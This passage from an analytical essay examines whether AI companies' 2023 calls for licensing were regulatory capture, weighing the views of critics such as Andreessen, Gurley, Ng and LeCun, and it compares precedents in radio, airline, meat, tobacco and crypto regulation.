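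Companies acting in their own interest may also disagree, because different regulators would suit them. A licensing agency would have asked OpenAI for outside testing and risk assessments, some of which OpenAI had already done for GPT-4. Google's plan would have put part of the burden on the banks and hospitals that used its models. Anthropic had been working with the Alignment Research Center on outside tests since November 2022, so mandatory outside testing would have required less change from Anthropic than from a company with no testers. IBM's preference for liability is also consistent with self-interest.

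This reply is plausible, but it can explain almost any position after the fact. Critics can say that Google did not ask for licences because it wanted a weaker regulator, but if it had asked for them, they could have said that it wanted a barrier to entry. A company changing its position when its commercial situation changed but its view of the dangers did not would be more convincing evidence of self-interest. A company asking for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be evidence against self-interest. Anthropic's registry is a modest example, since it would have applied to the largest training runs and spared most start-ups, but filing a form is a small burden for a company that can afford such a run.

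Different beliefs about the technology could have produced much the same division. OpenAI's leaders thought superintelligence was conceivable within ten years, while Clegg thought the talk of danger had run ahead of the technology. People who expect dangerous models soon have more reason to want developers to get permission before release. Such beliefs are hard to separate from business interests, because people may choose an employer whose views they share or come to believe what suits their employer. A company's position also did not always match its employees' views. In a July paper, Anderljung and colleagues, including Google DeepMind staff, considered licensing justified for the riskiest AI activities. A month earlier, Google had told NTIA that it preferred existing regulators.

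The companies' disagreement over licensing is evidence against Durbin's description of an industry united in pleading for regulation. It does not rule out that OpenAI was seeking an advantage, since a licensing requirement could have helped it compete with Meta's free models as well as with start-ups.

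## The charge of regulatory capture in 2023

Members of Congress welcomed Altman more warmly than they had most heads of technology companies. A CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023) contrasted his hearing with earlier ones, at which lawmakers had grilled executives about privacy and competition. The night before the hearing, he attended a dinner in the Capitol for about 60 House members, hosted by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT and took questions for two and a half hours, and had the chatbot draft a bill naming a post office after Lieu, according to News Sniffer's copy of the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. One attendee described the members as "riveted", KTVZ reported.

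Altman also planned to meet policymakers in capitals and major cities on six continents (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). On 24 May he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" and mentioned voluntary safety measures the labs were considering (quoted in The National, 2023). Sunak told them that regulation had to be agile and internationally coordinated.

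Some press coverage was more guarded. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* judged that Altman had "won the day" and called his request "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation may as well help shape it. It also questioned whether licensing was compatible with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech. A week later, Quartz doubted that the IAEA was a reassuring model for AI. North Korea had expelled its inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and in 2019 the agency's head said budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

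### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any other leader from the company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

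The statement contained no policy proposals. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that he wanted to unite people who disagreed about the details. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed their fears only in private. But Roose's article also described Altman's support for licences and an international agency, and critics soon treated the warning and the proposals as parts of one campaign.

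The list of signatories is evidence that the companies had not invented the danger. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely, and others who signed included professors who study pandemics, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Most of the signatories would have gained nothing from a licence that protected OpenAI. But they had not said that they wanted licensing, so their signatures are not evidence that it was the right response.

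### The leaked Google memo

On 4 May, twelve days before the Senate hearing, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo that seemed to reveal a commercial motive. The memo appeared in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with an introduction by Patel and Ahmad (2023). A "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that he had published the memo inside the company in early April.

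Sernau argued that open models were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in early March, outsiders adapted the model with a technique called low-rank adaptation. A developer trains a small set of adjustments to the model's weights instead of retraining the whole model, which can take a few hours on one consumer graphics card. Within weeks, university researchers had released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost $300 to train, and Koala, which cost $100. When people compared Koala's answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product if a free alternative was about as good.

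Patel and Ahmad had verified that the memo was authentic, but they disagreed with it and stressed that it was one employee's opinion. Hassabis also rejected its conclusions. The low prices covered only adapting a model that Meta had already paid to train, and Sernau himself called the method used to evaluate Vicuna "suspect".

The memo is weak evidence for the capture charge. Sernau wanted Google to publish some of its own smaller models and build on outsiders' work, and he did not suggest asking for regulation. Google then told the government that it preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency. Altman's threshold would also have exempted the small, cheap models that worried Sernau.

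Sutskever's remarks about OpenAI's commercial reasons for keeping its models closed are more relevant. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he said in March that publishing very powerful AI would be unwise, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was not talking about licences, though, and a company can keep its models closed without wanting the government to restrict anyone else's.

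### Licences as protection from competitors

In his June essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided the people who call for AI restrictions into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", names taken from Prohibition in the United States in the 1920s. As Fortune (2023) summarised his account, the Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the Bootleggers expected to get rich by selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, the Bootleggers were the chief executives who would make more money from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open source.

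Andreessen thought the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but by 2023 those banks were much larger. But their growth after the law passed does not prove that they shaped it to help them grow. Andreessen also counted AI safety researchers as Bootleggers if someone paid them to warn about AI. By that standard, most people paid to work on any danger would be suspect.

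Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, made a similar case at a conference in Los Angeles in September. He had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" and quoted George Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. His main example was Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had backed, whose technology could provide free wi-fi across a city centre. Hundreds of mayors were interested. Gurley said that in Philadelphia, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect themselves from such challengers, and similar rules spread to other states.

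According to Gurley, Verizon and Comcast wanted rules that would hold back others. Altman asked for a rule that would also bind OpenAI, which makes his request harder to interpret. But Gurley thought the way the labs talked about open models showed their purpose. He said they were spreading "a negative open-source message" in their meetings with the government "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat".

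Gurley ended by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, thought this was unfortunate advice for start-ups entering a regulated market. These start-ups have to deal with the rules whether or not their competitors wrote them.

In an October interview with The Australian Financial Review, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in start-ups, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would "crush innovation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

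In *Keep Open Source Free!*, published in November, Ng (2023) argued for regulating AI according to its use. He also described pressure on open source that had little to do with OpenAI. He wrote that some people in the United States wanted to keep the technology from rival countries, and that senior American officials tended to dismiss talk of extinction but worried about disinformation. If he was right, the companies' warnings of extinction had persuaded few of the officials who would have had to act on them.

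In a post on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" through massive lobbying. He told the scientists who warned about extinction that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. Futurism summarised his view that control of AI by a few companies was a far bigger threat than AI running amok. If regulation destroyed open-source AI, he expected a handful of companies in California and China to control what people read and see. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he also attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among the leading companies, which he said thought that only they could develop AI safely.

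LeCun's accusation fitted Altman best of the three men, because only he had asked for a licensing agency. Google opposed one, and Anthropic had asked for a registry and compulsory testing. Compulsory testing can also keep new companies out of the market, but LeCun did not distinguish between the proposals. He later repeated the charge against Anthropic when it published findings about an AI-driven cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

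Some of these critics also objected to much lighter rules. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. AI as Normal Technology's *What the executive order means for openness in AI* noted that it did not include licensing. Andreessen's firm still sent Biden a letter of concern, which the heads of the start-ups Replit and Mistral signed. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, Press Herald reported. Investors who opposed even a reporting requirement would presumably have opposed licensing no matter who proposed it.

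The critics also had money at stake. Mollman noted that venture capitalists might profit if the start-ups they had backed could challenge the leading labs more easily. Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving Llama 2 away, and a strict licence might have stopped it from giving away a more powerful successor. During the Bletchley Park summit in November, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied that not every safety rule amounts to capture, and that some challengers to the leading companies were also asking the government to intervene.

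### Distraction from present harms

Other critics thought the labs were getting too little regulation. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Baker said the statement distracted the public and regulators from harm that AI was already doing, such as algorithms that treat people unfairly, exploited workers, stolen data and damage to the climate. DAIR wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

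Baker suspected that AI companies warned about their products' terrifying power to advertise it, a different motive from the one Gurley described. They would gain from this even if no law followed. Andreessen, who disagreed with DAIR on most other matters, suspected some of the people building AI of the same vanity. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work on the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

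The writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to someone shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing. He also thought most of them meant well.

Hendrycks replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and,'" he wrote, in a thread that NPR (2023) quoted. He thought that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them.

DAIR's complaint applied well to Altman's licence, which would not have covered the chatbots already on sale and so would have done little about the harms Baker listed. There is less evidence that talk of extinction pushed those harms off the agenda. Sunak and the lab chiefs included disinformation in their list of risks, and Biden's executive order tried to cover the whole range of AI's risks and benefits. A stronger version of the complaint would be that officials spent some of their limited time and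 staff on a danger that might never arrive. Whether that was a mistake depends on how likely the danger was.

### Companies as authors of their own rules

A third group of critics doubted that companies should have so much say over their own regulation, even if the labs were not exaggerating or seeking a barrier. CNBC reported that the warmth of Altman's reception had worried some AI experts. A lawmaker who first learns about a technology from the person selling it may adopt that person's view of which problems matter, even if no one offers a favour or tells a lie.

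Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied this kind of influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* through 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In 15 of the interviews, the experts said the industry shaped policy through agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers consider. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13.

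Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of what Andreessen and Gurley warned about. The sample was small and the interviews were anonymous, so the findings are better evidence of how people close to the subject saw it than of what the companies did. Still, the experts described a danger that most public critics missed in 2023, which was that a lab could ask for a strict law, help write it, and use its influence to make the final version easy to obey.

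Excluding the companies would cut officials off from many of the people who knew how to test a frontier model, and Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. But officials also need other sources of advice, and Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and civil society and providing non-industry funding for AI research.

### The argument in four premises

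The critics who accused the labs of seeking protection rarely set out their reasoning in full. It has four premises:

1. Licensing raises the cost of developing advanced AI.
2. The extra cost falls hardest on newcomers.
3. The people who asked for licensing knew this.
4. They asked for licensing for that reason.

The first premise looks safe, because tests, audits and applications cost money, and so does waiting for an official to decide. A careful developer would arguably pay for most of these things anyway, as OpenAI had for GPT-4, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs. But that law would then raise costs more for a competitor that was not already doing the work, which strengthens the second premise.

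The second premise depends on the size of the companies and the design of the rule. Suppose that holding a licence costs $20 million a year, however many models a company develops, and that Castlemere is an established lab with $1 billion in annual revenue and Larkfield is a start-up with $20 million.

| | Castlemere | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Annual cost of the licence | $20 million | $20 million |
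| Cost as a share of revenue | 2% | 100% |
| Revenue left for everything else | $980 million | Nothing |

Castlemere would notice the expense but could easily afford it. Larkfield would have to spend everything it earned on compliance and pay its staff with investors' money. A group that gave its models away might have no revenue to cover the cost.

Altman answered by proposing to exempt less capable models. If the law does this and all of Larkfield's models fall below the threshold, Larkfield pays nothing while Castlemere still pays $20 million. As the companies now stand, the rule therefore favours the newcomer. This is a good reply to the claim that Altman's plan would have crushed small start-ups.

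Larkfield faces the barrier again when it tries to build a frontier model. Suppose that training one costs $100 million and that the model would bring in $110 million before a better one replaced it after a year. Larkfield would make $10 million without licensing, but would lose $10 million if it had to buy its first licence for $20 million. Castlemere already has a licence for its other models, so it could build the same model and still make $10 million. Larkfield would do better to stay below the threshold, where it would not threaten Castlemere's best products.

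To break even, Larkfield would need to earn $120 million from the new model, while Castlemere would need only $100 million. That is a real disadvantage, but the $100 million for training is a much bigger obstacle for a company of Larkfield's size. A legislature could reduce the difference by capping each company's licence cost at 2% of its revenue. At its present size, Larkfield would then pay $400,000, and someone else would have to pay the remaining $19.6 million, because testing a dangerous model costs just as much when a small company built it.

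The third premise is true of Altman, as his warning to the Senate about burdens on smaller companies shows. His defenders can say that someone hoping to profit from a hidden barrier would hardly point it out to the people voting on it, or offer to exempt small developers. His critics can answer that the warning did him no harm and made him look generous, and that the exemption would have covered only developers too small to compete with OpenAI. His statements fit either reading, so they show that he knew about the burdens but don't establish his motive.

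Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. People can benefit from a rule that they support for other reasons. Licensing reduces competition for surgeons, but a surgeon may also support it because she has seen untrained surgeons harm patients. To show that the benefit was the motive, a critic needs some evidence of what the person would have asked for with nothing to gain.

Some of the evidence favours Altman. He had called for regulation in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Gary Marcus also wanted licensing, and he had no frontier lab to protect. Critics can reply that people seldom write down a selfish motive, so it is unreasonable to demand a confession. They can add that Altman's 2015 plan did not include a licence, and that he asked for one only after he had a leading company to defend. But by then he had also seen what GPT-4 could do, and he might have asked for stricter rules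 only because his fears had grown.

Altman may also have had mixed motives, believing in the danger while finding it convenient that the remedy suited OpenAI. Perhaps he could not have said how much each mattered to him. Andreessen's theory allows for mixed motives, since his sincere Baptists help the Bootleggers without meaning to. But if sincerity makes no difference to the result, the critics can drop the fourth premise and argue about the rule instead. They would then have to show that the public would lose more from weaker competition than it would gain in safety. Gurley and Ng both said that restricting AI would do society great harm, but neither tried to weigh that harm against the risk that licensing was supposed to reduce.

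If benefiting from a position were enough to infer a motive, the critics' motives would be suspect too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, and they cite Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. An accuser's financial interest does not make the accusation false, just as Altman's did not make the danger imaginary. Andreessen conceded in his essay that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

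## Earlier industries that asked to be licensed or regulated

Critics could not show why Altman wanted licensing, so they relied heavily on precedent and, in Gurley's case, on Stigler's theory of regulation. Economists and historians have studied the precedents closely. Some licensing systems kept newcomers out for decades, while others mainly made products safer.

### Stigler's theory and his evidence

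*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) describes four benefits an industry can seek from the state's power to coerce people, which no private company has: money from the treasury, control over the entry of competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer vetting new competitors to receiving cash, because new companies would claim a share of any subsidy. For example, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry if refiners had not had to share it with every newcomer.

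Although the public pays for such rules and has far more votes than the industry, Stigler thought it lost because following the issue takes time and effort. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 a year each and brings ten companies $8 million each. The public loses $100 million and the companies gain only $80 million. But few people will spend an evening studying the rule to save a dollar, while each company can profitably spend millions defending it. Voters also cannot vote on the rule by itself, because they choose a representative every few years on the basis of many issues. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries may face an opponent whom all ten support.

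Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which began taking freight from the railroads in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. All three predictions held, although a highway department concerned only with protecting its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones. Stronger evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and therefore competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000. The damage a truck does to the road doesn't depend on how many stations it serves, so the rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railroads.

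Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected larger occupations, and those concentrated in cities, to be licensed earlier because they had more votes and could organise more easily. More than half of his statistical estimates were not significant, and many of those were in the opposite direction to his prediction. When he combined the occupations, concentration in cities mattered but size did not. Licensed occupations did have higher incomes than unlicensed ones, but Stigler claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from such comparisons. A later critique in ProMarket called his analysis crude and his two brief case studies hardly a comprehensive account of regulation.

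The theory also fits the AI debate less well than Gurley's use of it suggests. Stigler expected an industry to have trouble getting a licence if the people it would hurt were organised too. Veterinarians, for instance, got licences later in states with a lot of livestock, whose owners were their customers. The opponents of AI licensing in 2023 included Meta, IBM and some of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley, who easily had the means to follow the issue. Stigler also thought politics gave small firms more influence than their market share would. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. But those small refiners already existed, and the theory doesn't suggest that companies not yet founded would have similar influence.

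Sam Peltzman, another economist, thought the theory fitted trucking and occupational licensing but soon became harder to apply to the growing number of environmental and other "social" regulations, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A licence for frontier models would belong partly to each group, since it would control entry for the sake of safety.

### Radio: the chaos of 1926 and the act of 1927

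Hazlett (1990) recounts in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in November 1920 and that there were 576 stations by the end of 1922. Each needed a licence from the secretary of commerce under a 1912 law that Congress had written for radio telegraphy. In 1923 a federal court held that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, could choose a station's wavelength and hours but could not refuse it a licence, which made the licence closer to a registration.

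Hoover opened about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to large broadcasters such as AT&T and RCA. When the channels filled up, he stopped granting licences despite the court's ruling, and newcomers had to buy an existing station. In 1926 RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, including $800,000 for the frequency. The Chicago Federation of Labor, a group of trade unions, asked for a free licence instead and learned that no frequencies were left.

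Established broadcasters liked this system and wanted Congress to make it legal. At a conference Hoover held in November 1925, before interference had become a serious problem, they called for an end to new licences and to any further sharing of airtime. They also voted down a proposal to widen the broadcast band by about half.

In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled, in a case against the Zenith Radio Corporation, that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not control radio stations' wavelengths or hours. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and Hoover did not appeal. By December some 75 new stations had gone on the air and about as many had changed wavelength, often to one a competitor was already using. A magazine complained that listeners now heard their favourite programmes through squeals and whistles.

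In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission. The commission could issue a licence if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commissioners began by returning stations to their old assignments. In April they refused to widen the band to make room for more stations, because listeners would have needed new sets to receive them. They interpreted the public interest as favouring applicants with superior equipment, enough money, skilled staff and the ability to broadcast continuously. Established commercial stations could easily meet these criteria.

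Stations belonging to the new national networks gained the most. They received 21 of the 24 "clear channel" assignments the commission created, each with high power and little interference. Small and irregular broadcasters lost their places, and nonprofit stations had to share crowded frequencies and take poor hours. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. The commission was partly responsible, because stations limited to unpopular hours had little chance of raising money, but the Depression was also reducing college budgets.

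Scholars disagree about why Congress chose this system. The Federal Judicial Center gives the conventional history, in which Congress acted to stop the interference. The economist Ronald Coase accepted this in 1959 but thought Congress had made a mistake. He argued that if people owned frequencies as they own land, courts could stop trespassers and owners could sell to whoever valued the frequencies most. In his view, the government needed only to define the rights and auction them.

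Hazlett replied that Congress knew about this solution and rejected it. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected the Chicago station WGN by ordering a competitor to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from its frequency, because WGN had used that frequency first. Within weeks Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to give up any claim to own their frequencies. Clarence Dill, the senator who wrote the act, said that chaos on the air "will be righted as a matter of business" and that he was more concerned about the future. Hazlett concluded that the act was a bargain in which established broadcasters got protection from newcomers and politicians got influence over a powerful new medium.

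Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that Congress understood the alternative but think it had a respectable reason for rejecting it. Members feared that a few owners would control what Americans heard. Luther Johnson, a representative from Texas, observed that if a trust bought every newspaper, competitors could start new ones, but they could not replace radio stations in the same way because frequencies were limited. The act also barred foreigners from holding licences. This reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, so the ban is hard to see as a favour to the owners.

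The evidence of what the broadcasters wanted is stronger than the evidence of what Congress intended. The broadcasters asked for a limit on the number of stations before the breakdown that later seemed to justify one, and the commission granted it. Moss and Fein concede that policy favoured commercial broadcasters from the beginning, but not that Congress had planned this with them. In a later article on the Communications Act of 1934, Hazlett (2014) points out that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 act seven years later, when its results were visible, and treats this as key evidence of what Congress intended. But the re-enactment may show only that laws are hard to change once companies have built their businesses around them. Whatever Congress intended, the commission it created helped a few broadcasters become more powerful, although members of Congress had said they feared this.

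### Aviation: one system for routes and another for safety

Airlines also asked for regulation. In 1938 Congress gave federal officials control over which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, a power the Civil Aeronautics Board held from 1940. One airline executive told Congress that the industry wanted protection from "destructive competition", according to the Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation*.

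Airlines already flying could keep their routes. Sixteen of them became the "trunk" carriers, which served the main routes between cities. *Airline Deregulation Is Working* explains that an airline that wanted to enter a route had to prove that passengers needed the service and that it would not substantially harm existing airlines. An applicant likely to win many passengers from those airlines would therefore have had a weaker case.

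The board approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, report that passenger traffic grew by at least 14% a year between 1938 and 1977, which compounds to about a 165-fold increase, yet mergers reduced the number of trunk carriers from 16 to 11. In 1958, on 23 of the 100 busiest routes, one airline carried at least 90% of the passengers, and on another 57, two airlines together carried that share. After the war the board let smaller airlines serve minor cities but mostly kept them off the trunk routes, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than a tenth of domestic traffic.

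The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) also protected airlines by controlling fares. It usually approved general increases and rejected discounts, partly because discounts would disadvantage competitors. Economists found that airlines flying only within California, which were outside the board's authority, charged about half as much as the airlines it regulated. Congress ended control of routes and fares with a 1978 law, and the CAB closed in 1985. Borenstein and Rose find "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation", despite volatile profits and worries about the market power of large airlines.

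The federal government ran safety certification largely separately from economic regulation. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt divided the work between two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Administration certified aircraft and airlines and managed air traffic, while the CAB handled economic regulation but also wrote safety rules and investigated accidents, according to Navasarkian (2022). In 1958 Congress created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to take charge of safety. When Congress later abolished the controls on entry and fares, it left the safety rules in place. A new airline must still satisfy the FAA that its aircraft, crews and maintenance are safe, but it doesn't have to show that the country needs another airline.

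The FAA, which certifies aircraft as safe, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. This is closer to the weak regulator that most of the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared for AI than to the closed market that Gurley described. The high cost of certifying a new airliner also helps protect Boeing and Airbus from competitors, though designing and building one would cost billions anyway.

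Erick Erickson's Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in arguing against federal approval of AI models. He describes the CAB as an agency that airlines took over, but the 1938 law had protected them from the start. He also argues that start-ups cannot easily afford audits, which is a fair objection to an expensive safety test. But a start-up that raised the money could pass such a test, whereas the CAB would have rejected even a well-funded and skilled airline if it thought there were already enough of them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared AI rules with aviation regulation in 2026, and that precedent can support either side, depending on whether people have in mind the safety tests or the limits on new airlines.

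### Meat, cigarettes, social media and crypto

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. Large packers already had federal inspection for much of their export trade. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that they wanted to extend it because a government stamp would reassure foreign buyers and smaller competitors would have to meet the same standards. But the packers fought parts of the bill, including requirements that they pay for the inspectors and print dates on cans. Congress dropped the dates and had taxpayers fund the inspections. The packers won a weaker law, but it was also easier on small firms than the original plan because no firm had to pay for inspection.

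Inspectors could condemn a diseased carcass, and a packer could sell meat across state lines only if inspectors had passed it. This was a form of licensing in which officials checked the product for visible faults, but it did not limit the number of packers.

Philip Morris is a better example for the critics. It sold about half the cigarettes in the United States when it broke with its main competitors and supported FDA regulation. The resulting law of 2009 restricted advertising, which helps brands trying to win customers more than brands that already have them. Cigarettes on the market in February 2007 could stay there, but newer products needed the FDA's permission. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's leading brand. Yet the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups also supported it, because they expected it to reduce smoking. The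 law may have helped both Philip Morris and the public, which Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture at most.

Facebook's requests had less effect. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. Two years later he told a House committee that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful material. Facebook already employed thousands of people to review posts. Like Altman, Zuckerberg said the requirements should be lighter for small companies. By the time Altman testified in 2023, Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor the change to immunity that Zuckerberg proposed. A company can gain goodwill by asking for rules that legislators are unlikely to agree on, and it has no new rules to follow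 if they fail to act.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lobbied in 2022 for a Senate bill that would have made exchanges register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Some developers objected that the bill would help exchanges like FTX, because software for trading without a central company could not comply. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for misusing billions of dollars of customers' money. The bill would have required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, a protection FTX's customers lacked, although it might not have covered FTX's main exchange, which was in the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried had asked for regulation while committing fraud, but his dishonesty did not make the rule a bad one.

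### The marks of protective licensing

All of these companies stood to gain from the rules they wanted, so a company's self-interest does not show whether a licence is harmful or useful. The terms of the licence are a better guide, most importantly whether officials limit the number of companies, whether they control prices, whether established companies sit on the licensing body, and whether applicants face an objective safety test.

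| | Limit on entrants | Control of prices | Established companies on the licensing body | Objective safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, from 1927 | Yes, through a narrow band | No | No | No; a vague "public interest" standard |
| Airline routes, 1938–1978 | Yes | Yes | No | No; officials asked whether a service was needed |
| Aviation safety | No | No | No, but manufacturers' staff do much of the checking | Largely |
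| Meat inspection, from 1906 | No | No | No | Yes, for visible disease and dirt |
| New tobacco products, from 2009 | No | No | No | Partly; officials weigh the effect on public health |
| Altman's proposal, May 2023 | No | No | Not specified | Promised, but not yet written |

The limit on entrants did the most damage. Both the radio commission and the CAB could reject a competent applicant because there were already enough companies, and the limit was partly meant to protect those companies. Altman, Microsoft, Anderljung and colleagues, and the two senators proposed neither a limit on entrants nor price controls. Under their proposals, a frontier developer that met the standards would have received a licence even if it took customers from OpenAI, and it could have charged less for its models.

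OpenAI's international proposal came closer to the airline system. Under one of its options, leading developers would have agreed to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. Airlines in 1938 wanted relief from competition they considered destructive, and AI developers who believed racing was dangerous wanted something similar. The AI developers had a stronger public-interest argument, because a race to build dangerous models could harm people who had never bought one. An outside body would still have had to stop them from using the agreement to divide up the market.

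The third feature is less reliable than it looks. Members of a profession often sit on the state boards that license it, and they can use that position to shut out competitors. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, until federal competition authorities intervened and the Supreme Court upheld their decision in 2015. But the radio commission and the CAB, which protected companies on a far larger scale, consisted of presidential appointees. The conflict-of-interest rules in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework could have prevented AI companies from controlling their own licensing body in this way, but would have done less to stop honest officials from favouring companies they knew.

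The rules also often exempted whatever already existed. Airlines kept their 1938 routes and tobacco companies could keep selling their 2007 cigarettes, and those routes and products remained valuable for decades. Altman would have exempted GPT-4, but that exemption would have been worth much less because a language model becomes outdated within a year or two. OpenAI would have had to apply for a licence for new models above the threshold, just as a newcomer would.

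The 2023 proposals were weakest on the safety test. A meat inspector could see a diseased carcass, but no one had finished designing the tests that a frontier model would have to pass. The radio commissioners had a similar problem when Congress told them to serve the public interest without defining it, and they defined it by qualities that established stations already had. An AI agency without good tests might have done the same, judging applicants by their security, their staff and their record of safe releases. These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI would have scored well on all three, while a start-up applying for its first licence would have had no record to show.

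## 2023 and 2024: lobbying in Brussels and California

While Congress was still discussing licences, the European Union was already writing a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal placed strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on systems with "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and education. By 2022 legislators were arguing over whether the high-risk label should also cover general-purpose systems, which customers could use for hiring and many other purposes.

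On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft EU AI Act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He objected mainly to its treatment of high-risk systems, which might have included ChatGPT and GPT-4, but did not call the law inherently flawed. According to DW, he also told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard it would "get pulled back".

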